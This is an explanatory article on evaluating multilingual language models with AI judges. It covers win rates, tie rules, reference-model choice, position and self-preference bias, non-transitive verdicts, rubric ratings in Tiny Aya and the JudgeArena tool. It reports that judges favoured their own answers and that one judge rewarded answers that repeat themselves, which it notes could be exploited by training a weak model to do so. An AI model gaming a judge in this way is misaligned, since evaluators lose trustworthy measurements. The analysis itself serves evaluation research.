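Two AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max, compared each answer with the reference model's on correctness, completeness, reasoning, clarity and fluency in Lao. They were instructed to call a tie if the answers were "similarly good or similarly bad".

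Each judge compared every pair in both orders, which gives four verdicts per prompt. If a tested model averages 0.75 over the two orders with Gemini and 0.5 with Qwen, its score on that prompt is 0.625. Its final score is the average over all 500 prompts. The confidence intervals come from a bootstrap over the prompts.

The table shows each judge's scores, in percent, and the average of the two.

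| Model | Gemini as judge | Qwen as judge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2 | 48.9 | 51.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50.5 | 50.1 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5-High (reference) | 49.9 | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.0 | 47.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 45.2 | 52.8 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507 | 45.5 | 51.8 | 48.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 48.7 | 47.3 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-Plus (non-thinking) | 45.9 | 49.4 | 47.6 |
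| DeepSeek-V3.2 (non-thinking) | 48.0 | 46.4 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-Plus (thinking) | 47.7 | 45.2 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 46.3 | 45.5 | 45.9 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 44.6 | 45.7 | 45.1 |

All twelve averages lie within 6.4 points of each other. The intervals for a single judge extend 1.7 to 3.3 points either side of the score, so most neighbouring models are too close to separate.

These intervals are surprisingly narrow. If every prompt ended in a clear win or loss, they would extend about 4.4 points either side. With Gemini as judge, they extend 1.7 to 2.7 points, which is possible only if the tested model won in both orders or lost in both orders on at most about 15% to 40% of prompts. On the rest, the judge called at least one tie or changed its verdict when the answers were swapped.

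A win in one order and a loss in the other average to half a point under any tie rule, but a declared tie is worth half a point only because *LaoBench* sets λ at 1/2. If half of all verdicts were declared ties, giving ties no credit would lower a score of 50% to 25%. The published table doesn't include tie rates, so readers can't recalculate the scores under a different tie rule.

### Two judges, two rankings

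Each judge ranked itself first. Gemini gave itself 54.2% and Qwen3-Max 45.2%, while Qwen3-Max gave itself 52.8% and Gemini 48.9%. The 7.6-point gap between the two judges' scores for Qwen3-Max is larger than the range of the averages.

*LaoBench* aims to keep judges from scoring their own answers "whenever applicable", but its table includes judges' verdicts on their own answers. Without these verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Pro falls from first place to fourth, with 48.9%, and Qwen3-Max falls from fifth to eleventh of twelve, with 45.2%. Excluding them may overcorrect, because each of these two models' scores then depends entirely on a rival's verdicts.

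The preference seems to extend to some other Qwen models. Qwen3-Max scored four of the six Qwen models higher than Gemini did, and the other two lower. The judges agreed more on the five models from other companies, ranking eight of the ten pairs in the same order.

*LaoBench* reports a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two judges, but the scores in its table give a correlation of zero, whether or not the reference model is included. The reported figure may come from a different set of models or an earlier run.

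Averaging two judges' scores reduces the effect of either one's preferences, though Gemini 2.5 Pro's first place still depends partly on its own judgments. The bootstrap doesn't account for this uncertainty, because it resamples the prompts but keeps the same two judges.

Native Lao speakers also compared answers to 50 of the prompts, and the AI judges agreed with them 84% of the time. If that means 42 of 50 verdicts, the true rate could be from about 71% to 92%. This agreement is encouraging for a language with so little training text, but 50 prompts are too few to show which judge is closer to human opinion.

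### What unreadable verdicts do to a score

*LaoBench* counts replies that are still unreadable on the second try as ties, to avoid systematic bias. The rule favours neither model when the two are evenly matched, but it helps the weaker one otherwise.

Suppose a model scores 20% on the readable verdicts, and 5% of all verdicts are unreadable. With those counted as ties, its score is

0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 50% = 21.5%

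A share u of unreadable verdicts moves a score S by u × (50% − S). If 5% of verdicts were unreadable, a score of 80% would fall to 78.5%, and a score of 50% wouldn't change. *LaoBench*'s scores are so close to 50% that the same failure rate would move them by less than a quarter of a point.

The rule matters much more for weak models. A score of 2% would rise to 4.4% with no extra wins. If the judge's replies are unreadable more often in some languages, a weak model will seem to write better in those languages.

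Leaving out unreadable verdicts avoids this if the failures are unrelated to which answer is better. Lushtaku and colleagues appear to leave them out. Their sample run of 30 comparisons has three wins, two ties, 23 losses and two missing verdicts. The reported win rate of 0.143 equals (3 + 1)/28, which gives ties half credit and drops the missing verdicts. Under *LaoBench*'s rule, the same run would score 5/30, or 0.167.

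### When the reference is too strong

Lushtaku and colleagues also tested eight small open models on m-ArenaHard v2.0, a newer version with 498 prompts per language. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model than most of those tested, as the reference and Gemma 4 31B as the judge. The table shows win rates in percent. The last column is an Elo-style rating based on the same judge's verdicts on 1,000 comparisons with many opponents from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena).

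| Model | Arabic | Polish | Ukrainian | Chinese | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42 | 41 | 42 | 57 | 1103 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 6 | 6 | 4 | 23 | 886 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 6 | 3 | 3 | 20 | 854 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 5 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 643 |
| Tiny Aya Global 3.35B | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 600 |
| Apertus-8B | 4 | 2 | 3 | 13 | 586 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 499 |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 357 |

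Every model except Qwen3.5-9B scores between 0% and 6% in Arabic, Polish and Ukrainian. Olmo-3-7B is 211 Elo points above SmolLM3-3B, so it should win about 77% of their direct comparisons. In Polish they score 3% and 2%, both with intervals from 1% to 4%. The true gap in Polish may be smaller than 211 points, because at least half of the Arena comparisons are in English, but these scores couldn't reveal a gap of either size.

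The gap between two models' scores shrinks when both are near zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 100 Elo points multiplies a model's odds of winning by about 1.78. With that lead, the stronger model scores 64% against the reference if the weaker one scores 50%, but only 5.2% if the weaker one scores 3%. Chance variation also shrinks near zero, but by less. With 498 prompts, the 14-point gap is about 4.5 standard errors and the 2.2-point gap only 1.8, just short of significance. An evaluator would need more than six times as many prompts to detect the smaller gap as reliably as the larger one.

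The tie rule also has a large relative effect here. A model could reach 2% with 10 wins and no ties, or with 20 ties and no wins. If ties earned no credit, the second model would score zero.

### Why the Chinese scores are higher

The same seven models score 7% to 23% in Chinese. Their scores may be higher than in Polish because of something the models share, such as the reference or the judge, rather than because they write better in Chinese. Every model improves, even EuroLLM-9B, which its developers built mainly for European languages and which goes from 2% in Polish to 10% in Chinese. EuroLLM-9B's results are less certain than the others because Lushtaku and colleagues had to shorten some of its prompts.

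The reference model may be weaker in Chinese than in Polish. In the Bradley-Terry model, a weaker reference multiplies every tested model's odds of beating it by the same factor. From Polish to Chinese, Qwen3.5-9B's odds roughly double while SmolLM3-3B's rise about eightfold, so a weaker reference could explain part of the change but not all of it.

The judge may also make more mistakes in Chinese. Suppose it makes none in Polish but picks the wrong winner in 7% of Chinese comparisons. A model with no wins in Polish would then score 7% in Chinese, exactly as EuroLLM-1.7B does, and a model with 2% in Polish would score about 9%. This error rate fits the weakest models fairly well, but it would raise Olmo-3-7B-Think only from 6% to 12%, and that model scored 23%. It also can't explain Qwen3.5-9B's rise from 41% to 57%, because random errors can't push a score past 50%. Qwen3.5-9B may well be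 better in Chinese, since its developer, Alibaba, is a Chinese company.

Position bias is another possibility, because the judge saw each pair in only one order. If the judge favours the tested models' position more strongly in Chinese, all eight scores would rise. The language of the judge's instructions is a less likely cause, because no score changed by more than about two points when Lushtaku and colleagues repeated the test with translated instructions.

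Several of these causes probably contribute to the results. An evaluator could test for a weaker reference by repeating the Chinese and Polish comparisons with a different reference model. If the gap between the languages shrinks, the first reference was partly responsible. Swapping the answer order would test for position bias, and comparing the judge's verdicts with human verdicts on a sample in both languages would show how often the judge is wrong.

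The problem is worst when the reference can hardly write the language at all, since almost any readable answer then wins.

### Which reference ranks models best

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the choice of reference matters. They had five AI judges compare every pair of 22 models on their answers to the 750 English prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, about 866,000 comparisons in total. This let them use each model in turn as the reference and check the resulting ranking against the one based on all pairs.

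With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best reference was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-ranking model. The ranking it produced had a Kendall's τ of 0.957 with the full ranking, with only five of the 231 model pairs in the wrong order. The worst reference was o3, the strongest model in the set, with a τ of 0.818 and 21 pairs in the wrong order. With GPT-OSS 120B as the judge, o3 got 39 pairs wrong. Very weak references also did badly. On AlpacaEval, with 11 models, the worst reference was Falcon 40B, an old and weak model, with a τ of 0.600.

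A very strong or very weak reference model makes most prompts uninformative. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat all the other models, so those results give little information about which of the others is better.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the reference. On average, 45.5% of prompts were informative with o3 as the reference and 61.1% with o3 Mini. The figure for o3 is above a third because the judges distinguished clear losses from narrow ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reference for the small models above, had the fourth-lowest share, 53.5%, even though the models compared here were much closer to its level than those small models.

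For those small models, the share of informative prompts, where two models get different verdicts, must be far lower. If two models win 3% and 2% of comparisons and never tie, their verdicts can differ on at most 5% of prompts, or about 25 of 498. At that maximum, the better model is ahead on 60% of the informative prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting such a lead with 80% probability in a one-sided test takes 153 informative prompts. If 5% of prompts are informative, that requires about 3,060 prompts in each language.

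#### As important as the choice of judge

They also compared the rankings with human votes on Chatbot Arena. Depending on the judge, replacing the worst reference with the best raised τ by 0.16 to 0.30 in the detailed results, or by 0.18 to 0.31 in the paper's summary table. When all pairs were compared, replacing the worst judge with the best raised τ by 0.18.

The correlations with human votes were only moderate, averaging 0.48 with DeepSeek-V3, perhaps partly because people voted on their own prompts rather than on these 750. In the comparison with the full ranking, the same judge produced both rankings, so the result shows only how well a reference reproduces the judge's assessments, even when they are wrong.

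#### Choosing one in practice

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend avoiding an outside reference where possible. Comparing three models with each other takes the same number of judgements as comparing each with a fourth. When testing whether a new training method beats an old one, researchers can use the new model itself as the reference. For a full ranking, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a mid-ranking reference and a small trial first. In their data, ten prompts and three models were enough to predict fairly well which references would be informative.

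Whether a model is "mid-ranking" depends on which other models are in the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash suits Qwen3.5-9B, which scores between 41% and 57% against it, but is far too strong for the other seven. A reference also becomes outdated as models improve. *LaoBench* used one of the strongest models available as its reference, contrary to the recommendation here, but this worked because most of the tested models were about as strong. When *LaoBench* repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.1 as the reference, the scores shifted but the ranking stayed largely the same.

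In a multilingual test, a reference model can rank in the middle in English but near the top or bottom in another language, so the trial should cover each language. Using a different reference in each language would separate the models better, but scores of 40% in Polish and 40% in Chinese would then come from comparisons with different opponents. That loss is smaller than it seems, because a single model's strength can also differ between languages. An evaluator who mainly wants to rank models within each language should therefore use a different reference for each.

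### When verdicts go in circles

Ranking models by their scores against one reference assumes that if A beats the reference and the reference beats C, A would also beat C. AI judges sometimes give non-transitive verdicts that break this rule, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A judge that tossed a coin for every verdict would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all triples of models.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles in LLM judges' preferences on AlpacaEval, an English test with 805 prompts. GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair in both orders, and they counted a near-even preference as a tie. Its verdicts were non-transitive on 68 prompts (8.5%) for three models of similar strength, and on 4.0% of prompts for three models far apart in strength. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the figure was 21% to 23% in both cases.

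Most of these cases depend on ties. When Xu and colleagues counted every slight preference as a win, the 68 cases fell to 23. Their definition includes cases where A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. A reasonable judge could easily give those verdicts, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Ties arise from such small differences in the Rao-Kupper model described earlier. The 23 remaining cases, 2.9% of prompts, are a better measure of real inconsistency.

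Other studies also find that the rate depends on the judge. For long answers, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports violations in 4.7% of cases with GPT-4o, 12.2% with Llama 4 and 15.3% with Gemini 2.5. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) summarizes earlier research as finding that weaker judges produce more cycles. Much of the problem seems to come from position bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), cycles made up at most 1.7% of triples once the evaluators kept only verdicts that were the same in both orders.

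#### What happens to the ranking

The cycles mostly disappear in the averages. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models with each other and found no case where A beat B overall, B beat C, and C beat A. When they judged each pair once in random order, one cycle appeared, in which Qwen1.5 72B beat Yi 34B, Yi 34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5 72B.

Smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were evenly matched, and GPT-4o won 68% of comparisons with Claude 3 Opus, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have won about 68%, but it won 72%. Such gaps can change the order of models that are similar in strength. When each of the 20 models served as the reference in turn, only four kept the same place in all 20 rankings. Xu and colleagues attribute this to non-transitive verdicts, but chance would also move models up or down a place, as would using a reference much stronger or weaker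 than the other models.

Their remedy is to compare all the models with each other and fit a Bradley-Terry model. With a correction for answer length, this raised the τ with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 0.821 to 0.863, which means that the number of pairs in the wrong order fell from 17 to 13 out of 190. A version with fewer comparisons matches each new model only with opponents of similar strength, as chess tournaments do, and gives nearly the same ranking. For a table of 20 models, it needs about five opponents instead of 19.

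A modest gain in English may be larger in other languages. If weaker judges produce more cycles, rankings should depend more on the reference model in languages where the judge is weaker, though these experiments didn't test that.

### One model as both judge and reference

In *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rate answers in 72 languages, then used its ratings to improve a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. They tested the improved model on m-ArenaHard v2.0 in 23 languages. GPT-4.1 Mini both wrote the reference answers and judged the comparisons. To save money, they always put the reference answer first.

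This set-up can favour the reference because judges often prefer their own writing, as both *LaoBench* judges seemed to, and many prefer the first answer they see. Anugraha and colleagues acknowledge the advantage of the first position.

| Qwen3 30B | English | Average of 23 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.1 | 39.1 |
| Trained with *MR3*'s ratings | 57.3 | 45.2 |
| Trained with a rival rating model | 56.2 | 47.0 |

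The improvement from training is fairly convincing, because the reference model has the same advantage before and after. The averages rose by 6.1 points with *MR3*'s ratings and 7.9 with the rival's. Both gains are far larger than the intervals, which extend less than one point either side.

The comparison with GPT-4.1 Mini is less clear. If the judge picks the first answer regardless of quality in 10% of comparisons, every tested model gets only 90% of its true win rate, and a model as good as the reference scores 45%. The trained model's average of 45.2% could therefore mean it is slightly behind GPT-4.1 Mini or about as good. It is probably ahead in English, where it scored 57.3% despite any such bias.

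Position bias could also exaggerate the gap between languages. If GPT-4.1 Mini relies more on position when it is less certain, the tested model loses more points in languages that the judge handles poorly. Judging each pair in both orders would remove most of this effect, and would take no more judge calls if the evaluator used half as many prompts. Removing the judge's preference for its own writing would still require a different judge or reference model.

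## Tiny Aya: replacing win rates with ratings

Cohere had reported win rates for its multilingual models since the first Aya model, but stopped using them when developing Tiny Aya, a 3.35-billion-parameter model for 70 languages. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems with win rates and the method that replaced them. An AI judge now rates each answer on its own against written criteria, so there is no reference model.

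### What went wrong in Welsh

Early in development, Tiny Aya won more than 90% of its Welsh comparisons with Google's Gemma 3 4B. Salamanca and colleagues attribute this to Tiny Aya's ability to produce Welsh text at all, whatever its quality. The result raised the average win rate, but the developers still didn't know whether the model's Welsh was nearly as good as its English. They also couldn't tell whether Gemma's answers were better in other ways, such as accuracy, because the output language had dominated the judge's verdicts.

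A different reference model would have helped in Welsh, but small models differ so much in the languages they cover that no single one suits every language. Using a different reference in each language, as suggested above, would rank models better within a language but still wouldn't provide a common level of quality across languages.

Salamanca and colleagues also object that win rates vary too much. A small change in style can flip a verdict from loss to win, and in a small test set a few flips can noticeably change the average. This is their weakest argument, because they don't measure whether ratings do better. A change in style probably affects a rating less than a verdict, but the gap between two models' ratings is often small too. The ranking experiment by Gera and colleagues gives the argument some indirect support, since scores from 0 to 100 matched the human ranking slightly better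 than comparison with a reference did.

### Four ratings and a language check

The judge, GPT-4.1, reads the prompt and one answer. It rates the answer from 1 to 7 on each of four criteria, and the instructions describe what a 7, 5, 3 and 1 mean.

| Criterion | What earns a 7 | What earns a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Does everything the user asked | Ignores the request, or is in the wrong language |
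| Naturalness | Could be the work of a native speaker | Incomprehensible, or in the wrong language |
| Coherence | Logical and well ordered | No structure or logic |
| Accuracy | Correct, or impossible to check | Completely inaccurate |

Before each rating, the judge writes a short reason in English and names the worst error. The four ratings are then averaged and rescaled:

score = (average rating − 1) / 6

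Ratings of 7, 6, 5 and 6 average 6, which gives 5/6, or 83%.

Each criterion has the same weight, so a fluent, well-organised answer that is completely false can still score 75%, with ratings of 7, 7, 7 and 1. A perfect answer in the wrong language gets 1 for instruction following and naturalness but can still get 7 for coherence and accuracy, for a score of 50%. Mehrabi and colleagues instead had their judges rate each criterion and then give a separate overall score. That lets a judge give a low overall score because of one serious error, but nobody knows how the judge weighs the criteria.

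Because the score is lenient about language, Salamanca and colleagues also use FastText, a language-identification program, to check whether each answer is in the prompt's language. They report the results of this check separately.

### Results in 66 languages

The table shows average scores on two translated test sets, Dolly (everyday prompts) and version 2.1 of m-ArenaHard. The figures in brackets are standard deviations across languages. The last two columns show the percentage of answers that passed the language check for the languages FastText supports.

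| Model | Dolly | m-ArenaHard | Right language, Dolly | Right language, m-ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Global | 86.9 (6.2) | 67.4 (6.1) | 97.4 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 81.1 (18.3) | 76.7 (15.5) | 96.4 | 94.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 77.6 (24.9) | 65.8 (23.2) | 94.1 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.3 (30.2) | 70.1 (28.5) | 94.3 | 92.3 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 61.6 (29.7) | 63.7 (24.4) | 91.2 | 86.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 43.5 (25.0) | 31.8 (20.2) | 88.3 | 82.2 |

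Tiny Aya has the best average on Dolly and by far the smallest standard deviation on both tests. Its lowest Dolly score is 62.6, in Wolof, while Gemma's is 20.5, in Shona. The standard deviations measure how much a model's scores vary across languages and are not margins of error. The paper gives no intervals for the scores.

The ratings are enough to answer the question about Welsh. On Dolly, Tiny Aya scores 85.4 in Welsh and 92.0 in English, while Gemma scores 27.0 and 97.5. Gemma may have been able to produce Welsh, since 94% of its Welsh Dolly answers passed the language check (59% on m-ArenaHard), but its Welsh was apparently very bad, with a naturalness score of 26.8. The published figures also imply an average of about 27 for Gemma on the other three criteria, against about 85 for Tiny Aya, so the content of Gemma's answers was rated poorly too. These figures are for the released model,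 and the early tests may have given different results.

A small spread doesn't mean high quality, because a model that wrote equally badly in every language would have no spread. On the English m-ArenaHard prompts, Tiny Aya scores 72.0, about the same as SmolLM3 (71.9) and far below Qwen3-4B (92.6). It scores 93.3 for naturalness but averages about 65 on the other three criteria, so its developers would gain little from making its English more fluent.

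#### Averages can still mislead

Tiny Aya beats Gemma by 9.3 points on average on Dolly, but Gemma scores higher in 35 of the 66 languages. Gemma leads by about 4 points on average in those languages, while Tiny Aya leads by about 24 in the other 31. Languages that Gemma can hardly write therefore inflate Tiny Aya's average lead, just as Welsh inflated its average win rate. Ratings let a reader see this in the table, because each model has its own score in each language.

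Ratings also don't remove the effects of translation. Both test sets were translated with DeepSeek-V3 and Cohere's own Command A Translate, which also translated training data for Tiny Aya. In the round-trip experiment described earlier, translating the prompts with a larger Aya model increased Aya Expanse's lead. A similar effect could favour Tiny Aya here, regardless of how the judge scores the answers.

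In m-ArenaHard, coding prompts had much lower translation quality than the rest. To fix this, Salamanca and colleagues used a language model to separate the ordinary text from the code, translated only the text, and put the code back unchanged.

#### Two models under both methods

Lushtaku and colleagues measured the win rates of Tiny Aya and SmolLM3 against Gemini 2.5 Flash on m-ArenaHard 2.0. The next table shows those win rates beside the ratings on version 2.1, all in percent.

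| Language | Tiny Aya, win rate | SmolLM3, win rate | Tiny Aya, rating | SmolLM3, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 5 | 5 | 72.2 | 59.0 |
| Polish | 3 | 2 | 70.9 | 40.2 |
| Ukrainian | 4 | 2 | 72.2 | 40.0 |
| Chinese | 12 | 14 | 70.2 | 68.6 |

In Polish, the strong reference makes the two models look almost equally hopeless by win rate, but their ratings are 31 points apart.

The ratings also help explain why every model's win rate was higher in Chinese than in Polish. SmolLM3's rating is 28 points higher in Chinese, so it probably writes better in Chinese than in Polish. Tiny Aya's rating is nearly the same in both languages, but its win rate is 3% in Polish and 12% in Chinese, which suggests that the reference model or the judge partly caused the difference. The two evaluations used different judges, though, and GPT-4.1 may not be equally strict in both languages.

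### Where the rubric came from

Salamanca and colleagues adapted their rubric from a shared task at WMT25, the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation. In *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) tested language models in 30 languages on translation, linguistic puzzles, open-ended questions, summaries and judging. Three of them later worked on Tiny Aya. The WMT25 rubric for open-ended answers had three criteria, and Salamanca and colleagues added accuracy.

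For the open-ended part, Kocmi and colleagues avoided translated benchmarks such as m-ArenaHard, which they consider too focused on code and mathematics to represent what most people ask. They prepared 100 questions with the help of language models and adapted them to 19 other combinations of language and script, and native speakers then edited the results. Nearly half of the questions mention a particular country or language, such as one about what the reader would change about middle schools in China.

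#### What human raters found

People rated the answers of 16 models to the same 46 questions in ten languages. The table shows seven of the models, with ratings from 1 to 7.

| Model | Naturalness | Coherence | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.94 | 6.20 | 6.24 | 6.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.80 | 6.22 | 6.25 | 6.09 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 5.65 | 6.09 | 6.17 | 5.97 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.57 | 5.95 | 6.10 | 5.87 |
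| Aya Expanse 8B | 5.10 | 5.75 | 5.73 | 5.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.75 | 5.35 | 5.40 | 5.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.88 | 4.43 | 4.49 | 4.27 |

All 16 models got their lowest ratings for naturalness, which also separated the best models from the worst most clearly. A win rate would have combined naturalness with the other qualities in a single score.

The ratings also bear on the Aya–Qwen comparison described earlier, in which the size of Aya Expanse's lead depended heavily on temperature. Kocmi and colleagues set the temperature to 0, and people still rated Aya Expanse 8B 0.36 points higher than Qwen2.5 7B, equivalent to 6 points on Tiny Aya's 0–100 scale. Because people gave these ratings, the lead doesn't depend on an AI judge.

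Human ratings are also close together. The ten best models score between 5.87 and 6.13, so on this test a 12-billion-parameter Gemma is only about a quarter of a point behind GPT-4.1.

The summaries show the advantage of an absolute scale more clearly. People rated Tower+ 72B's summaries between 5.2 and 6.3 in 11 languages, but only 2.49 in Egyptian Arabic. With just 18 summaries per language, the exact figure is uncertain, but the drop is unmistakable. A low win rate there could equally have meant that the reference model was unusually good in that language.

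#### How well AI judges used the rubric

Kocmi and colleagues gave AI judges the same rubric and compared them with the human raters in two ways. They checked whether each judge ranked each pair of models in the same order as people did. They also checked whether, in its ratings of pairs of answers to the same question, each judge agreed with people about which answer was better or whether the two tied.

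For open-ended answers, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 ordered 95% of model pairs correctly. On single pairs of answers, they agreed with people only 57% and 56% of the time. Small judges were only slightly better than guessing, which would give 50%, even at ranking models. Aya Expanse 8B ordered 58% of model pairs correctly and Mistral 7B 55%.

These results support using GPT-4.1 to compare models, but they don't validate all of Tiny Aya's scores. The WMT25 test of open-ended answers didn't include Welsh or the accuracy criterion. The WMT25 judges also rated each criterion in a separate call and gave no reasons, while Tiny Aya's judge gives all four ratings at once.

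GPT-4.1 also scored summaries much too generously. On each criterion, it gave perfect scores to almost all the summaries from between four and nine of the models. Salamanca and colleagues chose it partly because it was the strictest judge in their own tests, so its strictness seems to depend on the task.

Single ratings are still used for this kind of test. WMT26's *Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (2026) is a new edition for models under 10 billion parameters. *Task-Preserving Multilingual Instruction Tuning for Open-Ended QA in WMT 2026 MIST* (2026), one of the entries, used Gemma 4 to rate each answer with a single whole number from 1 to 5. With only five possible scores, many answers are bound to tie.

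### What direct comparison adds

Tiny Aya's four ratings allow 25 different totals, but many answers can still get the same total. On the English Dolly prompts, Qwen3-4B scores 97.7 and Qwen3.5-4B scores 97.9. With averages that high, more than two fifths of each model's answers must have received a 7 on all four criteria. The ratings can't show which of two perfect-scoring answers is better.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* measures how much information such ties can hide. Its judge, GPT-5, used a scale from 0 to 100, but its scores were still coarse enough to tie on 67% of pairs, so a finer scale does not guarantee finer judgments. In a second test, GPT-5 judged the same 7,000 pairs both by rating each answer separately and by comparing the two answers directly.

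| Measure | Separate ratings | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference labels when it chose a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement with ties at half credit | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 21.1% | 61.2% |

The last row concerns choosing the better of two answers. Random choice would achieve 0% of the possible gain and perfect choice 100%.

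In 3,662 pairs, the separate ratings tied although the reference labels favoured one answer. When GPT-5 compared those answers directly, it named a winner 98% of the time and matched the reference label in 78.5% of cases. GPT-5 had also given the separate ratings, so most of these ties came from the rating method. Agreement based on separate ratings also depends heavily on the tie rule. With no credit for ties, it would fall from 60.5% to about 31%, while agreement for direct comparison would stay at about 80%.

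The improvement is probably smaller in ordinary use. The 7,000 pairs include 500 easy ones with a deliberately unhelpful answer, and direct comparison didn't always help when the judge had to choose among four answers. The paper is also about picking the best answer to a single prompt, whereas Cohere uses its ratings to compare models across many prompts. According to the paper, simpler overall measures can be adequate for that.

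#### Do pairwise rankings track correct answers?

A judge might prefer answers that merely look better. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) tested this on five English benchmarks with known answers, turning the multiple-choice questions into open ones. A fairly small judge, gpt-oss-20b, saw pairs of answers without the solution and chose the one it was more confident was correct. Remeli and Hardt then fitted a Bradley-Terry model and compared its ranking of the answering models with their true accuracy.

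| Benchmark | Models | Model pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 12 | 4 of 66 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 10 | 4 of 45 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27 | 26 of 351 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 13 | 6 of 78 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 11 | 11 of 55 |

On four of the benchmarks, only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order. SimpleQA was harder for this judge, with 20% in the wrong order, but that rose to 38% when the same judge marked single answers as correct or incorrect. A judge that doesn't know the answer can apparently still get some information from comparing two attempts. Such comparisons could therefore be useful in languages where judges are weak, though the experiment tested only English.

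The result is surprising because in almost 60% of comparisons both answers were correct or both were wrong, so on correctness alone they should have been ties. Yet when Remeli and Hardt used only these pairs, the more accurate model still tended to win. One reason was that the judge favored answers that repeated themselves after giving the final result, which more accurate models seem to have done more often. The ranking was therefore right partly for a superficial reason, and a developer could exploit this by training a weak model to repeat its answers.

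Correcting for style and for the judge's preference for its own model family barely changed the rankings. But Remeli and Hardt kept only models whose accuracies differed by at least one percentage point, so the test doesn't cover models closer in accuracy than that. They also warn that style and bias can distort absolute measurements even when the ranking is right. Pairwise results can show that one model is more accurate than another without showing whether either is accurate enough to use.

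### Choosing between ratings and pairs

Side-by-side comparison is a better choice than rating when two models write the same language about equally well and an evaluator wants to know which is better. For example, the two Qwen models' ratings on English Dolly are nearly perfect and only 0.2 points apart.

Ratings are more useful than win rates for deciding whether a model is good enough to release in Welsh, finding what is wrong with its answers, or checking whether its Welsh is as good as its English. They also take fewer judge calls when there are many models. Rating six models on 500 prompts in 66 languages takes 198,000 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 990,000.

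One of Cohere's main reasons for switching was to compare Welsh with English, but ratings are least reliable for that comparison because judges can be more generous in some languages than in others. In the July 2026 experiment described earlier, the same bad answers scored higher in Hindi than in English by 11.5% of the scale, more than the 6.6 points between Tiny Aya's English and Welsh scores on Dolly. Salamanca and colleagues expect a rubric to give judges reference points that hold across languages, but they don't test this. To test it, native speakers would need to rate a sample in both languages with the same rubric.

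An evaluator can also use both methods, first rating answers to find which models can write a language adequately and then comparing those models directly. In Welsh, Cohere could have seen from Gemma's score of 27 that it was a poor reference before anyone averaged in the 90% win rate. Ratings also distinguish a tie between two usable answers, each scoring 95, from a tie between two unusable ones, each scoring 25, whereas a win rate counts both ties as half a point.

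## JudgeArena: testing a judge in each language before using it

Ratings and pairwise comparisons both depend on a judge that may handle some languages poorly. JudgeArena, an open tool that Lushtaku and colleagues published in August 2026, tests for this first by comparing the judge's verdicts with human votes in each language. By default, it leaves out languages in which the judge's agreement with those votes could be due to chance.

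JudgeArena runs AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and m-ArenaHard from a single command. Each benchmark normally comes with its own program, instructions and judge, usually a closed model that its owner can change or withdraw, so switching benchmarks changes several things at once. JudgeArena keeps each benchmark's prompts but lets the evaluator choose any judge and hold everything else fixed. It saves the settings of each run with a digital fingerprint of the judge's instructions, so anyone repeating the test can tell whether the wording has changed.

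Readers still need to check how JudgeArena scores ties. The sample run described earlier gives them half credit. An example on the package page for version 0.1.0, also by Lushtaku and colleagues, reports a win rate of 30% for three wins, six losses and one tie. This gives the tie no credit, whereas half credit would make the win rate 35%.

### Comparing the judge with human votes

The human votes come from Chatbot Arena and ComparIA, a similar site run by the French government. For each language with at least 100 votes, Lushtaku and colleagues randomly sampled up to 200 pairs, had the judge compare them, and calculated Cohen's κ between its verdicts and the votes, with a 95% interval. If the interval reaches zero, the judge may agree with people only by chance, so the tool excludes the language. Three languages failed this test, and the tool supports 33.

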